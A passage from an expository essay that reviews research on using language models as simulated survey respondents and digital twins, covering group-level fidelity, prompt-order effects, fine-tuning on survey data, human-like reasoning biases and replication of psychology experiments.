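A model that gives nearly the same answer for every group will still be right about some groups by accident. Suppose it puts trust in other people at about 60 percent for everyone. It will look accurate about any group whose real figure is near 60 percent, perhaps university graduates in one country. Its fixed answer on religious attendance may happen to match retired widows in another. These matches would not show that the model had learned about trust from graduates and about religion from widows. According to da Silva and colleagues, the distance between a group's real answer and the model's average answer largely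 explains the errors in the original study.

Errors that vary arbitrarily from topic to topic seriously weaken the case for treating a model's biases as evidence about a population, because such errors are about equally likely whether or not the population holds the attitude.

The four questions limit how widely the argument applies, however. Three of them ask about a person's own life or outlook, and few web pages reveal how happy divorced women in their fifties with part-time jobs tend to be. By contrast, people often write about what Republicans and Democrats think, and GPT-3 could predict people's votes from short descriptions of them. A model could also show machine bias on happiness and still have learned that writers associate nurses with women.

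### Order, labels and wording

Some of the arbitrary error may come from features of the prompt unrelated to the respondent. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 39 models multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual household survey. The models' answers depended largely on the order of the options and the letters attached to them. For instance, a model biased towards "A" will tend to choose whichever answer is listed first. After the researchers adjusted for these biases, the differences between models mostly disappeared.

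People answer some census questions almost unanimously and split evenly on others, but the models' answers didn't reproduce this contrast. A real person's answers are also related to one another. For example, someone who reports being retired is unlikely to report being 25. A simple classifier could distinguish the models' answers from real census responses almost perfectly.

The study also found that a model can seem to resemble a group simply because that group's answers are evenly spread. Suppose a model chooses between two options at random, and 50 percent of people in group X chose the first option, compared with 80 percent in group Y. The model's answers match group X's only because X is evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could predict which groups a model would seem closest to from how evenly spread each group's answers were, regardless of how developers had trained the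 model. This effect may partly explain some earlier findings about whose opinions models express, although it would not easily explain why naming a country moves a model's answers towards that country's.

These experiments mainly concern models' default answers, and a model given a description of respondents may rely less on the letters. But merely reordering the facts in a description, without rewording them, can change the estimated share of the public that holds an opinion by ten percentage points or more.

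A larger silicon sample does not remove the effect of the order of the facts. For a random sample of 1,000 people who are evenly divided on a question, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The same formula gives 0.3 points for 100,000 simulated respondents, yet an arbitrary choice about the order of the facts could still move the result by ten points. Pollsters also worry about question order, but they can vary it between respondents, and people are usually less sensitive to it, as they were in the study of life stories.

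Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't guarantee a stable result either. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt differed significantly over three months. A company can change the model behind a commercial service without telling users. Publicly released models avoid that problem, but their results can still differ between runs. When da Silva and colleagues ran Mixtral again with the original prompts, the probabilities were equivalent to those in the archived run, but the written answers were not fully equivalent. The two runs used different software and stored the model's numbers at different precision.

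### Accurate averages and wrong relationships

Bisbee and colleagues also show that a silicon sample can match a survey's averages and still mislead researchers. They had ChatGPT answer as people with various characteristics and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 for cold to 100 for warm. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies from 2016 to 2020, and would have been accurate enough for a newspaper that wanted only the public's average feeling toward each group.

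However, the simulated ratings varied less than real ones, which makes results look more certain than they are, even if the average is right. Suppose real ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and simulated ones have a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the average is 0.8 points for the real ratings but 0.3 for the simulated ones.

Social scientists also use surveys to learn which characteristics go with which attitudes. A regression coefficient estimates how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. The coefficients from ChatGPT's answers often differed significantly from those estimated with the real survey. According to the research notes *AI-generated survey data*, such coefficients frequently have the wrong sign. If the sign on age were wrong, for example, a researcher might report that older people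 feel warmer toward immigrants than otherwise similar young people do, when older people actually feel colder.

A model can also match the public's answers to each question but miss how those answers are related. Suppose half the public supports policy X, half supports policy Y, and 45 percent support both. A model could match both totals while treating the two opinions as unrelated, so that only 25 percent of its respondents would support both. A politician relying on the model would then underestimate how many voters want both policies. Da Silva and colleagues cite 2026 work by Williams and others that checks for this error by measuring how attitudes are related across questions.

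### Three conditions for representing a population

Boelaert and colleagues focused on how little the models' answers varied. Da Silva and colleagues thought this was only part of the problem, since a model can vary its answers by the right amount and still attach the differences to the wrong people. Their framework, Population Fidelity, scores three properties separately:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers in the same cell.
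- Adaptability compares the typical distance between two cells in the model with the typical distance in the survey. If the model has half as much variation as people, it scores 0.5. If it has twice as much, it also scores 0.5.
- Structure measures whether the same pairs of cells are alike or different. The researchers rank every pair by distance, once for people and once for the model, and take the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation counts as 0.

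With 687 cells, there are 235,641 pairs to rank. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

overall = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero. With an ordinary average, getting the total amount of variation right could make up for attaching differences to the wrong groups.

The researchers illustrate the framework with three imaginary models that all reproduce the public's overall answers exactly. The same point can be made with a yes-or-no question and three groups of equal size. The first three columns show the percentage of each group that answers yes.

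| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 70 | | | | |
| Model 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.87 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average in every row is 50 percent, so a pollster who looked only at the total would call all three models perfect. The models are also equally accurate, because each is wrong by 20 points about two of the groups. But Model 1 erases the differences between groups, Model 2 doubles them, and Model 3 swaps the results for groups A and C. A researcher could correctly identify which groups are furthest apart only from Model 2.

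Da Silva and colleagues applied the framework to the original study's Mixtral model and seven newer models, testing most of them both as released and after extra training on survey data. They either read the probabilities of the answer options or had the model write answers. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three scores in 159 combinations.

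The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because giving every cell the survey's average answer, regardless of who was in it, would have scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. Only seven of the 164 combinations did better.

The comparison with the average is slightly unfair to the models, because it uses the correct average from the survey being predicted. A model could predict the differences between groups perfectly and still be less accurate than the average if all its answers were too high by the same amount. But that model would have a high structure score, because a constant shift doesn't change the distances between groups. These models had low structure scores, so a wrong average can't be the only reason they did worse.

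Sampling error calls for more caution. National samples in the World Values Survey usually contain one or two thousand people, so dividing 15 of them into 687 cells probably leaves only a few dozen respondents in a typical cell. Some pairs of cells will look similar or different by luck, so a second survey of real people would not reproduce the ranking exactly. It would help to know the structure score a second human sample would get. If it were 0.9, the models' 0.06 would be a near-total failure, but if it were 0.3, the models would have recovered a fifth of what could be recovered. Luck also adds to the differences between the survey's cells, which makes the models' variation look a little too small by comparison.

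*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports the same kind of failure on other data. It tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics such as health, crime and politics. It described social groups to the models by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for particular groups were again less accurate than using the survey's average for every group. Ratto also worked on the Population Fidelity study, so the two studies are not fully independent. But they agree across different surveys and somewhat broader groups, so sampling error is less likely to explain the whole result.

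The study complicates the claim that errors are not tied to particular social groups. Across all questions, the models were less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities. That could be a social bias, perhaps because these people wrote less of the corpus. It could also result from machine bias. A model that gives everyone nearly the same answer will be most wrong about the groups furthest from that answer, and on many questions those may be the disadvantaged ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare advantaged and disadvantaged groups that are equally far from the model's usual answer. If the gap in accuracy remained, distance from that answer would not explain it.

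### Digital twins

Demographic descriptions contain only a few facts about a person. A digital twin is a model's imitation of one real person, usually based on their earlier survey answers. The simulations by Park and colleagues were digital twins in this sense.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tested whether twins could reproduce the results of its surveys. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Pew benefits if surveys still need human respondents, but it also has unusually good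 surveys to compare the twins with.

These results can be consistent with those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulations predicted 73 percent of individuals' answers, because a model can predict individuals well and still get the overall split wrong. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a policy and the simulations get 73 percent of individuals right. If the errors fall equally on both sides, the simulated poll will show 50 percent support. If every error turns an opponent into a supporter, it will show 77 percent. A model can also match the overall split while predicting individuals poorly. If 60 percent of the public is in favour, a model that assigns "yes" at random to 60 percent of people will match that total but get only 52 percent of individuals right (0.6² + 0.4²).

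*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins of individuals across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin drew on its human counterpart's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the model without personal information. Many of these outcomes were less familiar than the questions in the General Social Survey, which researchers have asked and published for decades. That may explain part of the difference from the results of Park and colleagues.

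The study sorts the errors into five distortions. The twins' answers were stereotyped, following demographics more closely than people's answers did. They also varied too little from one twin to another. The twins represented some kinds of people better than others, and their answers showed ideological leanings that their human counterparts lacked. Finally, the twins were too rational, answering more like informed, careful reasoners than most people do.

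Only some of these distortions fit the definition of machine bias. If twins are consistently too rational, the error comes from the machine, but a researcher can predict it and perhaps correct for it. The arbitrary errors that Boelaert and colleagues describe are more troublesome, because a researcher can't use the error on one topic to predict the error on the next.

### Why differences between groups shrink or grow

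Pew found that twins exaggerate differences between groups, while Boelaert and colleagues found that models compress them. One reason both can be right is that "variation" may refer to differences between groups or to disagreement within them. The two add up to the total:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

Suppose two parties are the same size, and 70 percent of one party's supporters and 30 percent of the other's favour a policy, but a model puts support at 95 percent and 5 percent.

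| | First party | Second party | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Model | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The gap between the parties has grown from 40 to 90 points while disagreement within each party has nearly vanished, so a study would report exaggeration or compression depending on which of these it measured. The total variance has not changed. This fits the Pew Research Center's May 2026 summary of earlier research, which found that AI estimates tend both to stereotype groups and to understate disagreement.

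The way researchers record answers can produce the same pattern. If a model correctly estimates a 60 percent chance that a Republican will favour a policy and a 40 percent chance that a Democrat will, and the researcher records only the most likely answer for each person, every Republican will be recorded as in favour and every Democrat as against. Drawing answers at random according to the probabilities would avoid this. Da Silva and colleagues found that the choice between probabilities and written answers affected the amount of variation between groups more than it affected their other measures, and they recommend comparing compression and exaggeration only within one method.

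Still, Boelaert and colleagues did measure differences between groups, so these explanations can't account for the whole conflict. The results also depend on the topic. Da Silva and colleagues had 52 combinations to compare, leaving aside Mixtral and the models with extra training. The model compressed the differences between groups in 43 of them, including every combination for happiness and political ideology. It exaggerated the differences in the other nine, all on religious attendance or trust. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the exaggerated differences seldom matched the real ones.

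Ratto found a similar dependence on the topic. On some questions, the models erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. A plausible explanation is that a model exaggerates differences where its corpus contains a well-known stereotype and gives a standard answer where it does not. Writers often discuss how men and women differ, but may write less about which groups struggle to see a doctor. If so, the exaggerated differences are some evidence of what people say about groups, but the missing ones are not evidence that the groups are alike.

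The amount and kind of information in the prompt may also matter. Pew's profiles contained many facts about each respondent, which gave the model more cues for inferring a type. But more information does not always lead to exaggeration. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulated supporters of each party were too evenly divided. Estimates for party groups were off by 10 to 14 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from finding errors in simulated responses, but exaggerated differences would have helped it as much as understated ones.

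### Better models

Defenders of silicon samples can point out that much of the evidence comes from old models. Mixtral and the version of ChatGPT that Bisbee and colleagues used are both several generations behind. A stronger model might infer more from the same description, as larger models did with the colour of bananas.

Newer models have not fixed the problem so far. Da Silva and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, and six models with public weights and roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters. On happiness, for example, every model scored high on accuracy, but structure was the weakest score for almost all of them. The three leading models Ratto tested also did worse than the survey average, and Verasight found no improvement from using newer models or simulating more people.

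These studies do not rule out improvement. None of the public models in the first study was especially large, and most of the models it tested had been post-trained, which can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses, so a base model's answers might vary more. But if Abdel Haq and colleagues are right that many texts reveal little about their writers, a better model trained on the same corpus may not help much.

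If machine bias is as arbitrary as Boelaert and colleagues suggest, averaging several models should reduce the error. The average of four models with independent errors of about 10 points each would typically be off by about 5. Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so some errors might cancel. Averaging would not restore differences in people's answers that all of the models understate.

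The results are better for elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polls. This gap is smaller than the studies of attitudes might lead one to expect, though 14 races are too few to measure it precisely. Elections are also a favourable case for synthetic data, because most people vote for their usual party and the corpus contains the results of earlier elections in the same states.

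Defenders have a stronger example in market research. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that used 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The study had models respond to each product in words and then converted the responses into ratings, which avoids some of the trouble with numbered options. This method reached about 90 percent of the reliability of the human surveys. However, the surveys asked people what they thought they would buy, and nobody checked what they bought. A model could also rank the products well without capturing which groups disagree about them.

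### Richer descriptions and training on surveys

Another reply is that demographic facts alone were never enough, and researchers should give the model more information about each person. Park and colleagues' work supports this for individuals, but Pew's results and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* show that digital twins given a great deal of information can still misrepresent both individuals and the public.

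The kind of information may matter more than the amount. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, another Verasight study, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with a nationally representative survey of 1,500 adults. They switched to GPT-5, had it reason before answering, and added each person's voting record and a measure of their attitudes. None of this reliably improved accuracy, and the extra information sometimes reduced it. The model could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones and on subgroups. A person's voting record helps with questions about politicians, but it may lead a model to predict partisan answers to a question about parking. An interview or an earlier answer on the same subject is more likely to help.

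Training a model directly on survey answers might teach it the group differences that web text leaves out. Da Silva and colleagues tried this with CultureLLM, which trains a model on a country's typical answers to selected World Values Survey questions and on paraphrases of those questions. They made German and Mexican versions of six models and tested them on four questions that were not in the training data.

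The German training raised the overall fidelity score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. The Mexican training raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23. On average, both lowered the score slightly. Within Mexico, the Mexican training moved the models' average answers closer to the survey's but did not improve the fidelity score. The training also reduced median adaptability, from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico, but hardly changed structure.

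This is what one would expect from training on national answers. If every example labelled "Mexican" has the same answer to a question, the examples don't show the model that Mexican students and pensioners differ. The Mexican training would have looked modestly successful if the test had measured only the national average. There were exceptions, including one German model whose fidelity score on happiness rose by 0.37, but the researchers found no consistent benefit.

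Training a model on subgroups' answers would be a fairer test of the defenders' idea. Da Silva and colleagues tried a version of this on only one model, with about 2 billion parameters, and structure remained its weakest score. They regard the comparison as a diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, because the training methods also differed in data and targets. A larger model trained on answers from many subgroups might do better, especially on questions similar to those it was trained on.

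If that worked, social scientists could extend an existing survey to new questions. It would give less support to the idea that web text records public attitudes, because the model would have learned the differences between groups from survey answers.

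## Whether human-like reasoning errors are absorbed or remembered

Web text may contain too little information about how groups differ, but it may contain too much about reasoning errors, because psychologists publish papers and textbooks that describe them in detail. A model that makes a human-like error may have learned it from ordinary people who made the error in their own writing, or it may be repeating what it read about an experiment.

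### Two classic problems

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the framing effect with a story about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described by deaths: 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The risky programme saves 200 people on average (600 × 1/3), so the two programmes differ only in risk. In the first group, 72 percent chose the certain programme, compared with 22 percent in the second.

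Their best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, from 1983, describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

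P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

If 5 percent of women like Linda are bank tellers, and 80 percent of those are feminists, only 4 percent are both.

Many textbooks, articles and blog posts now include both problems, usually giving the popular answer and explaining why it is wrong. A model could learn to give either answer from such a page. If it repeats the popular answer because it has read about the experiment, it would do so whether or not people still made the mistake, and a researcher would learn more from the original paper.

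### From GPT-3 to current models

In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 made several human-like errors on problems from cognitive psychology, including the conjunction fallacy. Hagendorff and colleagues, also in 2023, reported that human-like reasoning errors had emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have reasoned better than its predecessors, or it may have recognized the type of puzzle. In either case, its greater accuracy made it a worse guide to human reasoning, because people still made these errors.

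The errors did not disappear from later models in general. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of the situations it gave them. Bias was up to 39.5 percent lower in larger models, and more specific prompts reduced it by up to 14.9 percent. The effect of size is hard to explain if models simply copy human error, because a larger model usually predicts its corpus better and so should reproduce the writers' mistakes at least as faithfully as a small one. Perhaps larger models are better at working out the correct answer, or at remembering it.

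A low bias score doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way to the correct answers or remembered them. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to repeat the most common patterns of word use in their training data. A model could answer the Linda problem correctly because the right answer often follows Linda's description in that data, then fail on an unfamiliar problem with the same logic.

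Some tests also use "framing" for something other than Tversky and Kahneman's effect. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models answer inconsistently about the same facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics when a question is reworded. Its questions name either the correct answer or a wrong one, and the paper attributes the errors to models reasoning from the false assumption in the question. Neither description in the disease problem contains anything false, so a model that is easily misled by false assumptions could still treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" alike.

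### Stronger than human biases in moral choices

Language models can show a bias more strongly than people do, though one might expect errors absorbed from people to be about as strong as people's. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result, when costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule.

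A preregistered second study with 490 participants found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", an error that people did not make, so the wording of the question affected the models' decisions even when the physical action was the same. For example, a model may say no when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, but also say no when asked whether to stay silent, which amounts to advice to report it.

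The two biases are different kinds of evidence. People show omission bias, so the models could have absorbed it and then exaggerated it, although a cautious chatbot might also learn to advise inaction during post-training. The study found no preference for "no" in people, so that bias is better explained by something about the models. A researcher who tested only one wording of each dilemma could easily have mistaken this preference for a moral view.

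Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar problem in earlier comparisons of models with people. Just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements. They conclude that the earlier claims about those judgements do not hold up.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training produces cognitive biases. Earlier research had found some of these biases in pretrained models, but models trained to follow instructions were often more biased. That training could have introduced the biases or brought out something the models had already learned.

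The researchers chose two models with public training data and recipes: OLMo-7B, an early relative of OLMo 3, and T5-11B, an older Google model. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the benchmark from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each test compares a neutral question with a version that contains a trigger for the bias. For anchoring, the pull of a number one has just seen, the neutral question is how much to allocate to some purpose. The other version first adds a question about whether to allocate more than 74 percent. The score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the expected direction.

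To measure how much chance matters, they first trained each pretrained model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. The bias scores averaged across the three runs correlated with those of the developers' own instruction-tuned version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are moderate, although the models had learned from the same, or nearly the same, instructions. As with social stereotypes, one model's score on one bias is therefore not very reliable.

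They then swapped the instruction data, a step they call cross-tuning. They finetuned OLMo on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that T5's developers had used, and T5 on Tulu-2, the collection of conversations used for OLMo. Training each of the four pairings of model and dataset with three seeds produced 12 models. The models' bias scores should group by instruction data if that caused the biases, and by pretrained model if pretraining did.

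The researchers compared the models by treating each one's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measuring the distances between points. The last column gives the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
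| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same parent were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4 percent for models with the same instruction data. Only the grouping by parent was significantly better than chance. When the researchers compared 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, instruction data had a detectable effect too, but the parent still mattered more. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two sets of instructions.

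This is good evidence that pretraining shapes cognitive biases more than instruction tuning does, at least for models of this size and these instruction sets. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a lot. The study also tested only four pretrained models, two in the main experiment and two in the check.

### Why pretraining is not the same as human error

The experiment compares whole pretrained models, so it can't show that the models learned to reason badly from people who reason badly. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training procedure as well as in their corpora, and any of these could give a model its own pattern of biases. Even if the corpus is responsible, the biases could come from ordinary conversations or from psychology textbooks.

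Some of the scores also fit badly with simple copying. The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue a sure outcome compared with a likely one. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Before instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and 0.04 on one of two tests of belief bias. Afterwards it scored −0.13 and −0.32, which indicates biases in the opposite direction to people's. T5's scores rose to 0.17 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues chose the two models partly because they differed in this way. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 had positive ones.

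So pretraining on human writing inclined one model towards a human error and the other away from it. Another difficulty is that the pretrained models hardly showed these biases before instruction tuning, when their scores were near zero. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias, which becomes visible only once a model learns to answer questions. That is plausible, because a model that barely understands a question will give much the same answer to both versions of it. But they inferred the latent bias from later behaviour and did not observe it directly.

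A more direct experiment would be to pretrain the same model on different corpora and then give each version the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. Researchers have done it with small models to study social stereotypes, but a model has to be able to follow a fairly complicated story before it can show the conjunction fallacy.

### Three explanations and how to test them

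Models may absorb human-like reasoning errors from ordinary writing. People who recommend an operation may mention its survival rate while people who oppose it mention the death rate, so a model learns to match its recommendation to the wording. Models may also reproduce answers from published experiments. Their training text includes reports that most people choose the feminist bank teller, and they give the answer that usually follows the question. The errors could instead come from the model's own workings, such as a tendency to choose the option marked "A" or to give too much weight to a word that is irrelevant to the logic.

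The last explanation can produce errors that look human even if no writer made them. Suppose every doctor in the corpus reasons perfectly, but the word "survive" appears more often near good news than "die" does. A model that relies on such associations, learned from people's writing, may recommend an operation when told it has 90 percent survival and advise against the same operation when told it has 10 percent mortality.

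The explanations predict different results on three tests.

| Origin of the error | Classic problem in new words | Experiment nobody has published | Model trained without psychology texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | Error remains | Model errs as people do | Error remains |
| Published experiments | Error weakens | Model errs only if the problem resembles a known one | Error disappears |
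| The model's own workings | Error may change with irrelevant details | Model matches people only by coincidence | Error remains |

The easiest way to test whether a model is remembering an error is to reword the problem. According to *Meaningless is better* (2024), Suri and colleagues wrote a new version of the Linda problem because the original was in models' training data. It describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. Participants who answered correctly understood that two things together are less probable than either alone. GPT-3.5 failed to apply this rule and apparently chose its answer because the woman had not confirmed that she was interested in reading. This makes it less likely that the model was repeating the famous answer, but its reasoning was not much like people's. *Meaningless is better* also found that models reasoned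 more logically when words likely to trigger a bias were replaced with meaningless codes. This suggests that word associations are a cause, though it can't show whether those associations came from writers who made the error.

Rewording can also reveal that a model has memorized the right answer. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) hypothesizes that models associate the name "Linda" with the correct response. Its test puts a solved example before each question and changes the person in the example from Linda to Bob, which should make no difference to a model that understands the logic. The test then compares the number of problems a model solves only with Linda to the number it solves only with Bob. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a model solves 18 only with Linda and 6 only with Bob. If the name were irrelevant, those 24 problems should split about evenly, and 18 or more would favour Linda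 by chance about once in 90 tries.

A model may still recognize a reworded problem, so some researchers write entirely new material. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used new general-knowledge questions, new confusing sentences and a new scenario about destructive obedience, modelled on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving others electric shocks. New material rules out word-for-word recall, but a model trained on accounts of Milgram's experiments may still recognize the plot and repeat the original finding.

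Researchers could test this more directly by taking an open corpus, deleting every page that describes the biases, and training a model on the rest. They could then compare it with a model trained after deleting the same amount of unrelated text. If both models still chose the feminist bank teller, recall would not explain the error. The deletion would be difficult because marketing blogs, investment guides and self-help books describe the same experiments. Even then, the error could come from ordinary writing or from the model's own workings. To tell those apart, researchers would need to test whether the model's errors match people's on problems that are new to both.

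### Predicting experiments that were not yet public

The largest test of that sort covers social science experiments in general, not only reasoning errors. In 2024 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported using GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They described imaginary respondents to the model, showed it the messages or questions from each version of an experiment, and asked how these people would respond. They took the difference between its average answers to two versions as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.85.

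To control for memory, the researchers separately examined studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The predictions were still highly correlated with the results, which GPT-4 could not have recalled. This is the strongest evidence against recall as a complete explanation. The original researchers had also preregistered all 70 experiments, recording their plans in advance, so the archive should be less affected by selective reporting than an ordinary collection of published papers.

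However, a new experiment can test an old idea, so the control for publication dates rules out memory of the particular result but not knowledge of the field. A model trained on a hundred studies of persuasion has a good chance of predicting the next one, as a psychologist would. Pooled forecasts from ordinary people were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so much of the necessary knowledge may be common sense. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

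GPT-4's estimates were consistently too high, despite their high correlation with the real effects. In a commentary on the version published in *Nature*, Bickley, who works in economics at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that the model estimated effects to be around twice their real size. The model was slightly more accurate for White and Republican samples. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

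### Reproducing published findings

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 154 experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The experiments came from 50 randomly selected articles in five psychology and management journals, and all used written or pictured scenarios, such as a description of a difficult manager. The researchers excluded studies that depended on personal experience, bodily measurements or group interaction, because a model can't take part in them as a person would. They gave GPT-4 the original materials where possible, collected 1.5 times as many answers as each original study, and analysed them in the same way.

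The final version of Cui and colleagues' study covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the three models reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects, meaning that they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. But when the original study found no significant effect, the models found one in 68 to 83 percent of cases. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) tested 133 published findings, mostly about the effects of media, and reproduced 76 percent of main effects but only 27 percent of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In the first version of Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reproduced 47 percent of interactions.

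Some of the extra significant results may be real. GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals, and its samples were 50 percent larger. For example, a correlation of 0.10 in a study of 200 people is not significant, because the threshold for that sample size is about 0.14. In a simulation with 300 answers, the threshold falls to about 0.11, and a correlation 1.43 times as large (0.143) is significant. The simulation may have detected a small effect that also exists in people. But if there were no effect, a well-behaved test would give a significant result only 5 percent of the time, and it seems unlikely that enough of the original studies missed real effects to explain rates of 68 to 83 percent.

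Li Ning, who led the study, suggests that distracted people give noisy answers, while thousands of answers from one model come from much the same respondent. Consistent with this, 97 percent of GPT-4's confidence intervals in the study's first version were narrower than those in the original studies. As in simulated surveys, the reduced variation makes results look more certain, so even a difference that exists only in the model can be statistically significant.

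The high success rate is also odd for a simulation of people. Cui and colleagues cite a project in which only 36 to 47 percent of published psychology findings replicated with new human participants, though another project reached 85 percent. Suppose 60 of 100 published effects are real. A model that behaved exactly like people would reproduce about those 60, plus a few others by luck. A model that reproduces 76 must have shown at least 16 effects that people do not. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead detect weak effects that human replications miss. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without repeating the same 156 experiments with new people.

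The researchers' safeguard against GPT-4 recalling published results was weaker than the publication-date test. They argued that GPT-4's training data usually excludes the full text of articles from subscription journals, and when they asked it for details of several of the articles, it could not supply them. But the abstracts are normally free to read and often state the main result, and a model may retain the direction of a finding without being able to recite the sample size. The study did control for other things, including the choice of articles, the materials and the method of analysis, so its success rate does not come from a few famous examples.

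The false alarms are evidence against exact recall, since a model that had memorized the results should have reproduced the null ones too. They fit better with a model that has learned what psychologists expect to find. Researchers usually test plausible hypotheses, so a model that behaves as those hypotheses predict will reproduce most successful studies, but it will also show effects where many failed studies found none. It could have learned those expectations from journals or from everyday writing about how people behave. Experiments whose true results contradict both the theory and common sense would be the most informative, because a model could get them right only if it had learned something about people that the researchers did not know.

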